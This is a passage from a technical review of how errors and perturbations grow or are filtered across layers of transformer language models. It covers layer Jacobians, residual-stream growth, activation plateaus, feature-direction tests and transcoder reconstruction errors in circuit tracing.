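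Λ = (1/L) ln(‖J_L…J₂J₁u‖ / ‖u‖).

An exponent of 0 means the perturbation keeps its size, and 0.69 means it doubles at every layer. Researchers usually report the exponent for the direction that grows most, where the ratio is the largest singular value of the matrix product. The gain χ averages squared growth over all directions, so the corresponding exponent for a typical direction is ½ ln χ, which is usually much lower.

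*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports these exponents for two small language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), at different points in training. The single-layer exponents leave out the growth of the residual stream itself, so they measure how a perturbation grows relative to the stream. The whole-stack exponents measure its absolute growth. Coherence is the log growth over the whole stack divided by the sum of the layers' separate log growths, all in absolute terms.

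| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single-layer exponent (relative) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent (absolute) | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In a typical layer of the trained 70M model, the most sensitive direction grows tenfold relative to the stream, compared with twofold before training. These factors would multiply across layers only if each layer mapped its most stretched direction onto the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose two layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and leave all others unchanged. A perturbation can grow by a factor of 100 if the two directions match, but by only 10 if they are at right angles, in which case the coherence is 0.5.

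We can use the table to calculate how much a perturbation grows relative to the stream across the whole stack. In the trained 160M model, the most stretched perturbation grows by a factor of e^(12 × 0.58), about 1,050. The coherence and the single-layer exponents together imply that the stream grows by a factor of about 270 over the same layers, so the relative growth is only about fourfold. The same calculation gives about eightfold for the untrained model, and between fourfold and tenfold for the 70M model before and after training. These figures are rough because the published numbers are rounded, but they show no sign that training greatly increased relative growth across the whole stack. But the stream's size here covers all 16 tokens of the prompt, and a few tokens with very large activations could account for most of its growth. Farid also used only eight prompts.

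Farid takes the falling coherence to mean that training makes successive layers' stretching directions line up less, but a direct test in larger models suggests a different reason. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They compared each layer's 64 leading output directions with the 64 input directions that the next layer stretches most. The overlap was at or near 0.016, the value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. They attribute this largely to the architecture, because an untrained copy of OLMo showed it too. Coherence can fall even when alignment stays at chance level if training concentrates each layer's stretching in fewer directions, because the previous layer's output will then mostly lie outside them.

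Their other measurements do show such a concentration. Fernando and Guitchounts computed an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the squared growth. For a perturbation passing through all the layers, it was 326 in the untrained OLMo and about 42 after training. In Llama it was 6.7, and they conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end. But a low effective rank doesn't require the other directions to disappear. If a network stretched one direction by 1,000 and carried the other 4,095 forward at full size, its effective rank would be 1.06. The measurement shows that an error's growth depends heavily on its direction, but not how many features get through.

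### The growing residual stream

The stream also grows substantially in larger models. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured the length of the activation vector in a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, or roughly a hundredfold in total. Between layers 10 and 38 it grew about eightfold, whereas the linear growth in variance that Kedia and colleagues found would only have doubled it.

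In such a model, a perturbation that keeps its absolute size shrinks by 99% relative to the stream by layer 38. To grow relative to the stream, it needs an absolute exponent above 0.27 in the early layers and above 0.075 in later ones. A positive absolute exponent is therefore not enough to show that errors are growing faster than the signal.

In the same study, Li, Leng and colleagues reported that perturbations mostly converged in shallow layers and diverged markedly in deeper ones. They changed one entry of the activations at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, and labelled each entry of the next layer's output divergent if it changed by more than the original entry had.

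This test can easily miss growth, because a layer can spread a change over many entries. If a perturbation kept its overall size but spread evenly over a token's 5,120 entries, each entry would change by only 1/72 of the original amount. With such an even spread, the overall change could grow seventyfold and every entry would still count as convergent. The divergence in deep layers is better evidence, since a single entry that changes by more than the original perturbation means the absolute size has grown. But neither version of the test compares the change with the size of the stream, and the published maps show only one input sentence, "Cats are animals". The test doesn't establish that early layers remove errors, and measurements of the overall size suggest the opposite.

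### What each part of a layer does

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured the parts of a transformer layer separately in a 28-layer Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

The feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately, amplified randomly oriented perturbations in all but the first few layers. Its average squared gain was above 1 in those layers and rose towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues could predict this gain closely in most layers from the size of the weights and the activity of the neurons, using the same kind of averaging as the theory of untrained networks. So a trained MLP amplifies a random perturbation about as much as an MLP with equally large random weights would.

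Attention also amplified perturbations. The attention block's largest gain was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A disturbance changes both the token vectors that attention averages and the weights of the average. The entropy of the weights was 40% to 80% of its maximum. The weights were therefore spread out enough to shift with small changes in the scores, which they would not do if every token put all its weight on one other token. This spread weakens the earlier suggestion that attention could filter out small errors by giving low-scoring tokens almost no weight.

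Normalization had the opposite effect. It divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size S and removes the part of a perturbation that points along the vector. For a random perturbation in 1,536 dimensions, that part accounts for only 1/1,536 of the squared size, so nearly all the damping comes from the division. If the MLP has an average squared gain of 4 and S is 10, the MLP adds only 4/100 of the perturbation's squared size to the stream, and the layer's χ is about 1.04. With S = 1, χ would be 5. When S is below 1, normalization enlarges the perturbation.

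Normalization therefore limits the growth of perturbations in trained models, as the theory of untrained networks describes. As the residual stream grows, each layer responds less to a perturbation of a given absolute size. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements on Llama are consistent with this. They split each layer's Jacobian into the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and a remainder R. The size of R relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. If R's response to a perturbation had no preferred direction, these ratios would correspond to χ falling from about 14 to about 1.4.

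Jaca and colleagues credit the residual connection with promoting stability, but their own formula shows that it cannot damp anything by itself. If a block responds to a perturbation u with a change v, the squared size of the result is

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v.

The first term is the full original error, carried forward by the residual connection. The total can fall below ‖u‖² only if the last term is negative, meaning the block's output partly cancels the perturbation.

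Some trained layers seem to shrink small perturbations. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the Jacobian's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix rescales one of its characteristic directions, so perturbations along most of these directions shrink. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues clustered near 1, as we would expect if the layers carried nearly everything forward unchanged. In the Llama layers, however, the characteristic directions are far from perpendicular, so a perturbation that combines several of them can still grow even when each component shrinks. As in the ordered regime of untrained networks, shrinking a perturbation also isn't necessarily error correction.

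Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token and followed the perturbation through complete layers. Its absolute size grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and fell in the last few. If the residual stream grew by 8% per layer, as in the larger Qwen model, a perturbation of constant absolute size would shrink by about two thirds relative to the stream over 15 layers. The fall at the end is harder to interpret because the larger model's stream also shrank in the last layer.

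The size of the disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This rules out a hard threshold at this very small scale, but not a smooth filter, which could also produce a weak, proportional response.

### Noise added at every layer

The Jacobian studies mostly follow a single disturbance. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, instead added fresh random noise at every layer, to each weight matrix and each activation that feeds one. The noise was a fixed fraction of the size of whatever it disturbed, so this is a relative test and the growth of the stream does not confound it. For small noise, the amplification G is the relative size of the change in the output divided by the relative size of the noise. If an error from any layer has the same effect on the output, then

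G² = G₀² + cs²L,

where G₀² comes from the first and last steps of the network, c is a constant, and s is the factor by which the network multiplies each layer's output before adding it to the stream. With fixed s, squared error grows in proportion to depth. With s proportional to 1/√L, as Noci and colleagues proposed, the last term is constant.

Trained image classifiers followed this pattern. With pre-norm and layer outputs scaled by 1/√L, deeper networks tolerated as much noise as shallow ones. When Tarawneh kept the residual connections but held s constant, deeper networks again tolerated less noise. Residual connections therefore limit noise only if each layer's contribution is small relative to the residual stream. In GPT-2 models of 12 to 48 layers, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a noise level between 1.01/G and 1.13/G, so the amplification of tiny errors predicted the tolerance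 for large ones well.

This prediction has limits. Two small Pythia models, from the family that Farid measured, failed a basic check because their amplification changed with the noise level. Exponents for tiny perturbations may therefore be a poor guide to how those models handle larger errors. Training with noise roughly doubled the tolerance of shallow networks but helped deeper networks less.

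An experiment by Li, Leng and colleagues suggests much greater sensitivity. Setting the smallest 5% of activations to zero at every layer reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. If the activations were normally distributed, these would make up less than a hundredth of a percent of the total squared size, equivalent to noise of about 0.8%. Tarawneh puts the typical collapse point at noise of 10% to 80%. The two experiments use different models and measures of failure, and deleting small activations is not the same as adding random noise, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a real difference in robustness.

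### Perturbations near the rounding limit

Researchers who estimate growth by running a model twice and comparing the results cannot make the perturbation arbitrarily small. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) perturbed the input of Llama 3.1 8B along directions with very different singular values. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value was 615 and the smallest was nearly zero. Perturbations of size 0.1 grew more along directions with larger singular values, as the Jacobian predicts. Perturbations of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew by similar and enormous factors in all directions.

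The model's 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so most changes as small as 10⁻¹⁰ disappear in rounding. Occasionally, one changes the value a number rounds to. Later layers then round differently too, and the output jumps by an amount that hardly depends on the direction of the original change. Dividing a jump of 10⁻⁴ by the original 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent gain of a million. Islam and colleagues report median changes of exactly zero alongside average gains in the hundreds of thousands or millions, which fits this explanation.

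Averaging removes the effect. Along the most sensitive direction, where the true gain is 615, a single comparison gave a gain above 900, while averaging over 100 slightly disturbed runs gave about 600. The same behaviour appeared at smaller perturbations with 64-bit numbers and at larger ones with 16-bit numbers. Jaca and colleagues, who used 16-bit numbers, found a floor at around 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Rounding can change a model's answer if two tokens are almost tied. At a point constructed to have such a tie, Islam and colleagues found that neighbouring inputs 10⁻¹⁰ apart produced different top tokens roughly 16% of the time. We can infer very little about superposition from this, because interference is far larger than these perturbations. In the earlier example with 50 active features, it had a standard deviation of 0.11 in each reading, about a billion times their size. The gains measured for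 perturbations of size 0.1 are more relevant, although they are absolute and so include any growth of the residual stream.

### Random, sensitive and feature directions

Most of these tests perturb the stream in either a random direction or the most sensitive one, and interference need not resemble either. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, so its stream for 16 tokens has 8,192 dimensions, and a random perturbation's component along any particular direction is typically only about 1/90 of its size. A perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows roughly 750-fold in absolute size over the whole stack, but a random perturbation would grow only about eightfold through its component in that direction.

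*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares how much perturbations grow along random directions and along more meaningful ones in four open language models. The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives of the final layer with respect to a middle layer over many texts and later token positions, which picks out directions with large, consistent effects on the output. Perturbations along these directions grew more than random ones, as did perturbations along the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. In Qwen3-14B, the principal components after the first five showed about as much growth as the lens directions. The growth of the residual stream cannot explain the difference from random directions, because the comparison is within the same model and between the same layers.

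Principal components cover the part of the space that the network uses most, though they are not individual features. Tests with random directions may therefore underestimate how far interference spreads. None of these measurements tracks a misread feature along its own direction, so they don't show whether later layers amplify such an error or are unaffected by it.

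## Activation plateaus and the evidence for error correction

A derivative describes the response to a very small perturbation, so it can miss a filter that removes errors up to a certain size and lets larger ones through. To find such a filter, researchers perturb the residual stream at an early layer by increasing amounts and measure how far the activations move at a late layer. Most designs for computing in superposition require the later layers to correct errors. If the later layers do this, the late activations should hardly change until the perturbation passes some threshold, and then change quickly. Researchers call the range with little change an *activation plateau*.

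### Plateaus in trained models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found the effect in GPT-2 Small. They took ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation vector after the first layer towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed as soon as the rotation began.

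A rotation of 40° is large, but rotating towards a random direction spreads the change over many features. In the earlier example with 50 active features and 4,000 dimensions, the activation vector has a length of about √50, or 7. Rotating it by 40° towards a random direction leaves the noise in each inactive reading at 0.11, because that noise depends only on the vector's length. The active readings fall from 1 to cos 40°, or 0.77, and nearly all of them would still exceed a threshold of 0.5. A rotation towards one absent feature would raise that feature's reading to 0.5 after only 4°. Any network that applies thresholds to sparse features could therefore have a long plateau along random directions, so such a plateau is weak evidence, and comparing plateaus in different directions is more informative.

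In Heimersheim and Mendel's second test, perturbations towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than perturbations towards a random vector. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after a follow-up study, Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Both kinds of direction were differences between a target and the original activation, so moving along them also subtracted the original activation. On average, directions with this subtraction change the output more than directions without it, which may explain much of the result.

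In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an early activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In trained models, the late activations typically stayed close to those of the first prompt, jumped near the middle of the path, and then stayed close to those of the second. They call the flat areas *stable regions*. In models with random weights, the late activations moved almost in proportion to the early ones, and the jump became sharper as training went on, so the plateaus result from training and not from the architecture alone. The jump was also sharper in larger models.

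In the smallest Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues found no jump along the path between two similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and they conclude that such prompts probably share a region. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not for Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, however, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Plateaus build up gradually across layers. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recorded the activations at every later layer. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. We would expect this if every layer applied a mild filter. For example, the curve 3t² − 2t³ leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and moves values in between towards the nearer end. Applying it three times reduces an error of 0.3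 to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. When Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the number of layers fixed and moved the whole experiment deeper, the plateaus remained but were less sharp, so the early layers seem to do more of the filtering.

### Other explanations for plateaus

Part of the effect comes from how researchers measure the change. Many published curves use the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change, so a tenth of the change gives only about a hundredth of the divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the divergence rose in a step even when they perturbed the final layer, where no later layer could have corrected anything. When they measured the distance between late activations instead, the plateau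 was a straight line with a gentle slope, though the steep rise after it remained.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested two other possible causes of the plateaus. Normalization could hide a perturbation by rescaling it, but a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm had nearly identical plateaus. That version was first trained with LayerNorm, so a model that never had it might behave differently. Attention could also produce plateaus, because small changes in the scores of low-scoring tokens have almost no effect. But freezing the attention blocks' output at its average over the path made little difference, while freezing the MLPs' output removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive at the boundary, where unusually many of their neurons switched on or off. These tests cover one model and mainly use prompt pairs that show a clear plateau.

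Locating the effect in the MLPs doesn't explain why they learned it. A model that predicts text well has to give similar answers to inputs that differ only in irrelevant details, and such inputs have slightly different activations. Learning to ignore those differences would create plateaus around real activations even in a network with fewer features than dimensions. Random vectors are unlike the activations that occurred in training, so training would not have made the model robust around them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could reflect this general robustness. They also suggest that later layers may return activations to a curved surface that contains the realistic ones, without correcting individual features.

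Giglemiani and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using artificial activations more realistic than random vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a real GPT-2 activation into its learned directions, then replaced each direction with another that is active about equally often. A more careful method also preserved each direction's overlap with the strongest one. Activations made this way behaved almost like real ones as targets for a perturbation, with the steepest rise at a distance of about 22, compared with 21 for real targets and 26 for random ones. But as starting points, they had plateaus no more pronounced than those of random vectors, and activations made with the simpler methods had even weaker plateaus.

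If a network corrected each feature separately, and the autoencoder had found the right features, any sparse combination of them should have a plateau. The result suggests that either the autoencoder's directions are not the features the model uses, or the protection depends on which features occur together. The second possibility would fit learned robustness better than it would fit the theoretical designs, in which correction works for nearly all sparse combinations.

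Larger models also respond differently to real and artificial activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) followed circular paths through pairs of activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Between two real activations, the output of the next few layers changed slowly, then quickly across a barrier, then slowly again. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones usually had no such barrier. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones in 94% to 98% of comparisons. A single layer showed no clear difference between real and artificial pairs, which agrees with the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large.

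Finlayson and colleagues also inserted artificial activations at one layer and followed them through later layers. At many layers, these vectors became shorter, while real ones grew moderately. A vector shrinks only if the layer's output points partly against it, which would rarely happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After several layers, the artificial vectors grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction, but an artificial vector has no correct value to return to. The result therefore shows that later layers make activations more typical, but not that they restore features disturbed by an error.

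### Feature directions and their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test aimed at individual features. If each feature has its own threshold, a perturbation along one feature's direction should get through more easily than an equally large one split between two features, since each half may stay below its threshold. They took the last-token activations a of 30 short web texts and rotated them at layer 2:

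a(θ) = a cos θ + |a| u sin θ,

where |a| is the length of a, and u is a unit vector at right angles to a, pointing in the direction under test. They measured how far this moved the activations at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the 30 texts. For each pair of directions, they calculated the largest change that each direction could cause alone, and defined the end of the plateau as half of the smaller of these two values.

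They used three kinds of direction that might be features:

- *contrastive* directions, which are average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", for 33 concepts including gender, wealth, French and Python;
- MELBO directions, which an optimizer chooses to cause the largest possible change in a later layer;
- the 33 most active directions of a sparse autoencoder.

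The controls were random directions, principal components, and averages of 30 differences between unrelated activations. This last control has the same statistics as the contrastive directions but no shared concept.

For each pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the proportions of the mixture and fitted the points where the plateau ended with a curve called a superellipse:

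(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

Here x and y are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, and x₀ and y₀ are the sizes needed along each direction alone. At p = 2 the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture is as effective as a pure direction after adjusting for the two directions' different sensitivities. As p grows, the curve approaches a rectangle, where each component has its own threshold regardless of the other.

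To see how large the effect is, take two equally sensitive directions. An even mixture of size s has a component of s/√2 along each, so the plateau ends when 2(s/√2)ᵖ = x₀ᵖ. The mixture must therefore be

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as large as a perturbation along one direction. With completely separate thresholds, this factor would be √2, or 41% further. The last column of the table applies the formula to the median exponents measured in Gemma-2-9B.

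| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences of unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

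The 5% effect is small, and the fitted curves typically miss the measured points by 1% or 2%, so the evidence for the effect is its consistency over hundreds of pairs. Contrastive directions also had mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 in all six models tested and under every change to the layers, texts and measure of distance. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.

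### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

The superellipse comes from a model in which the response to a perturbation v depends on the sum

s₁|w₁·v|ᵖ + s₂|w₂·v|ᵖ + … + sₘ|wₘ·v|ᵖ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ its sensitivity. At p = 2, this sum equals vᵀAv for some D × D matrix A, which has only D perpendicular axes and one sensitivity for each. If these sensitivities differ, some mixture of highly sensitive features gets a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does alone. If they are all the same, every direction in the space is equally sensitive. The pentagon from the toy models is an example of the second case. Whichever way a unit vector points in the plane, the squares of its components along the five feature directions add up to 2.5, so the network cannot favour those five directions over the ones in between.

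Above p = 2, one large component counts for more than many small ones, and a network can favour more directions than it has dimensions. But an exponent slightly above 2 has little of this effect when there are very many features. With a million equally sensitive features in random directions in 4,000 dimensions, a perturbation along one feature also has small components along all the others. At p = 2.3, these contribute about 80 times as much to the sum as the feature itself, so a random direction would be almost as effective. The contributions become equal only at p ≈ 3.5.

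The two-direction fit assumes that the other features contribute very little. If real models contain close to a million equally sensitive features, the exponent for the true features must be well above 2.3, or the fit would have found almost no effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider their values a lower limit, because a contrastive direction only approximates the model's own feature.

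They tested this second point in a toy network with known features, in which 1,024 neurons remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 yes-or-no inputs, two of which are active. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. In the version with 8,192 inputs, the plateau ended at a perturbation size of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture of features and 5.9 along a random direction. When the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models. The test confirms that the method detects error correction where it exists, but it doesn't cover feature directions that overlap, because each feature has its own dimension at the input, where the perturbation enters.

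The result for sparse autoencoders can be right even though it looks inconsistent with an earlier post, *Finding features in transformers* (2026), which can also be right. In that post, contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones, while autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The exponent divides each component by the size needed along that direction alone, so a direction can need a large perturbation and still be more effective than its mixtures. The post also used the autoencoder directions most active on the particular input, while the later paper used those most active over 10,000 texts.

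An exponent above 2 isn't enough to show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also state in their summary that they cannot directly show computation in superposition. Contrastive directions lead from one group of real activations to another, so they may end the plateau early by pointing towards a neighbouring stable region. The control made from unrelated activations doesn't fully rule this out, because an average of 30 unrelated differences doesn't point towards any particular region.

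### Reconciling plateaus with measured growth

The measurements in the last section showed that trained layers amplify many small perturbations. This is compatible with the plateaus found in the same kind of model, because a plateau is flat only compared with the boundary. Suppose two early activations are 1 apart and the late activations they lead to are 10 apart. Plateaus cover 80% of the path between the early activations but account for only 20% of the change in the late ones. A small perturbation on a plateau then grows by a factor of 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5, and one at the boundary grows by a factor of 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. An experiment that measured absolute size at a real activation on a plateau would find growth, even though the perturbation has shrunk to a quarter of its original size relative to the distance between the two activations.

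Activation plateaus differ from the ordered regime of random networks, where errors and differences between inputs shrink together. On a plateau, small differences shrink relative to large ones, which is necessary for a network to remove errors without losing information about its input.

The response also depends on the size of the perturbation. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a gentle straight line in GPT-2, which agrees with the proportional response that Jaca and colleagues measured for very small perturbations. Both results are consistent with a filter that weakens small errors by a roughly constant factor. Such a filter would always leave some of the interference from early layers. The derivative at a real activation gives the slope of the line, but not the perturbation size at which the steep part begins.

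Experiments also differ in the direction they test. Farid's exponents follow the most stretched direction, while many plateau experiments use random directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the most responsive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The direction one layer amplifies most is usually not the one the next layer amplifies most. Fernando and Guitchounts found this in Llama even after removing the residual connection from the calculation, with an overlap only 1.2 times the chance level. In OLMo, however, training made the middle layers line up, so growth along some directions may continue over several layers there.

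Two perturbations of the same size at the same layer can have very different effects. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, rotating an activation raised prediction error up to 43 times as much as an equally large change in its length. Changing the length did more damage to subject-verb agreement. Plateau experiments that hold the length fixed don't test how models handle errors in length.

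The most direct evidence of recovery comes from following a perturbation from layer to layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1 over later layers. The component along the added vector also decayed exponentially in absolute terms, so later layers must have written something that partly cancelled it. Growth of the stream could raise the cosine similarity by diluting the added vector, but it would not shrink that component. The later layers may have removed the disturbance, or read it and passed its content on along other directions.

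The same filtering works against recovery when an error is large enough to push an activation across a boundary, because the activation would then settle in the wrong region. In Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues found that English and Chinese text occupy separate stable regions, and that moving an activation from the English region into the Chinese one usually makes the model continue in Chinese. When they adjusted the size of the push for each activation so that it landed at the point of slowest change in the neighbouring region, 6.6% of the next tokens on general web text were still not Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed size. The improvement is modest, but it supports the idea that these regions affect what the model does.

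## Reconstruction errors, interference weights and adversarial inputs

Most of the experiments in the last section disturbed a model at one layer, but interpretability tools can disturb every layer at once. A *transcoder* takes the input of an MLP and approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions. The approximation is never exact, so if researchers replace every MLP in a model with a transcoder, each layer adds its own error and receives the errors of earlier layers.

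### Replacing every MLP in a model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such a *replacement model* from an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature adds only to the output of its own layer. Their largest version had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%.

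The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases when attention ran as usual. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched the original less often.

Errors at every layer don't have to compound, as with fresh noise in untrained residual networks. If the transcoders' errors are unrelated to each other, and each has a squared size 10% of that of its MLP's output, the total error becomes a larger share of what the MLPs have written only if later layers turn earlier errors into new ones. This is likely in the replacement model, because the transcoders learned from the original model's activations and now receive disturbed ones.

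Reconstruction errors come from the analyst's tool. A dictionary with too few features would produce them even in a network without superposition, so they don't measure interference in the original model. They may also spread differently than interference would. In GPT-2 Large, the activation plateaus depended on the MLPs, which a replacement model removes.

Replacing a single layer's output is a better test of how the original model handles slightly inaccurate inputs. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) replaced the activation vector after one layer with a sparse approximation and ran the model's remaining layers unchanged. Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, their method changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.048. At that value, at most about 16% of the probability moves from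 some tokens to others. Methods that learn only to reconstruct activations did worse. Since models are more sensitive along some dictionary directions than others, the direction of an error probably matters here as well as its size. Inserting the approximations at every layer at once also made text prediction worse, though less so than with ordinary transcoders.

### Error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back in as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and the numbers that normalization divides by. The resulting model's output on that prompt is exactly the same as the original's. They draw the computation as a graph of active features, plus *error nodes* that hold whatever the transcoders missed. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so any explanation that leads back to one stops there. Removing the error nodes and unfreezing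 attention gives the replacement model that matched the original only half the time.

Error nodes can hide the whole explanation of a model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

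Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The *completeness score* is the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Over 100 prompts, the average completeness score was 0.902 and the average replacement score was 0.617. About a tenth of the influence is lost at a typical step, and this compounds to almost 40% after four or five steps. These scores describe influence within the graph, not how often a fully replaced Qwen3 would predict the same token.

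Cross-layer transcoders get better replacement scores than per-layer ones largely because their paths are shorter. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

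But the shorter path may not be the one the model uses. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, trained transcoders on a toy network whose circuits they knew. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the language model, a per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph moved to layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such chains exist because the residual stream grows, so a model has to keep strengthening a feature for later layers to read it. If so, the cross-layer graph hides part of how the model protects a feature from noise.

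Larger dictionaries will reduce the errors only slowly. The transcoders of Zhuo and colleagues left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, and doubling the number of features lowered this share by about 11% of its value. At that rate, halving the error would take about 75 times as many features. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share rose from 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19, then fell below 4% in the last layer. Interference that simply built up with depth would not produce this pattern, though reconstruction error also depends on how many features a layer uses.

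Adding the errors back makes the two models agree on the original activations, but not after a perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared difference of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine similarity would have a normalized squared difference of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the sizes of the changes still roughly matched. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalization, which can't adjust to limit a perturbation's growth.

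### Connections with no use

Even with a perfect dictionary, anyone studying circuits would have to separate useful connections between features from useless ones. Suppose feature i writes to the residual stream along wᵢ, and a later feature j reads from it along rⱼ. The strength of their connection is rⱼ·wᵢ. When features overlap, this number is almost never zero, even if the connection serves no purpose in the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these useless connections *interference weights*.

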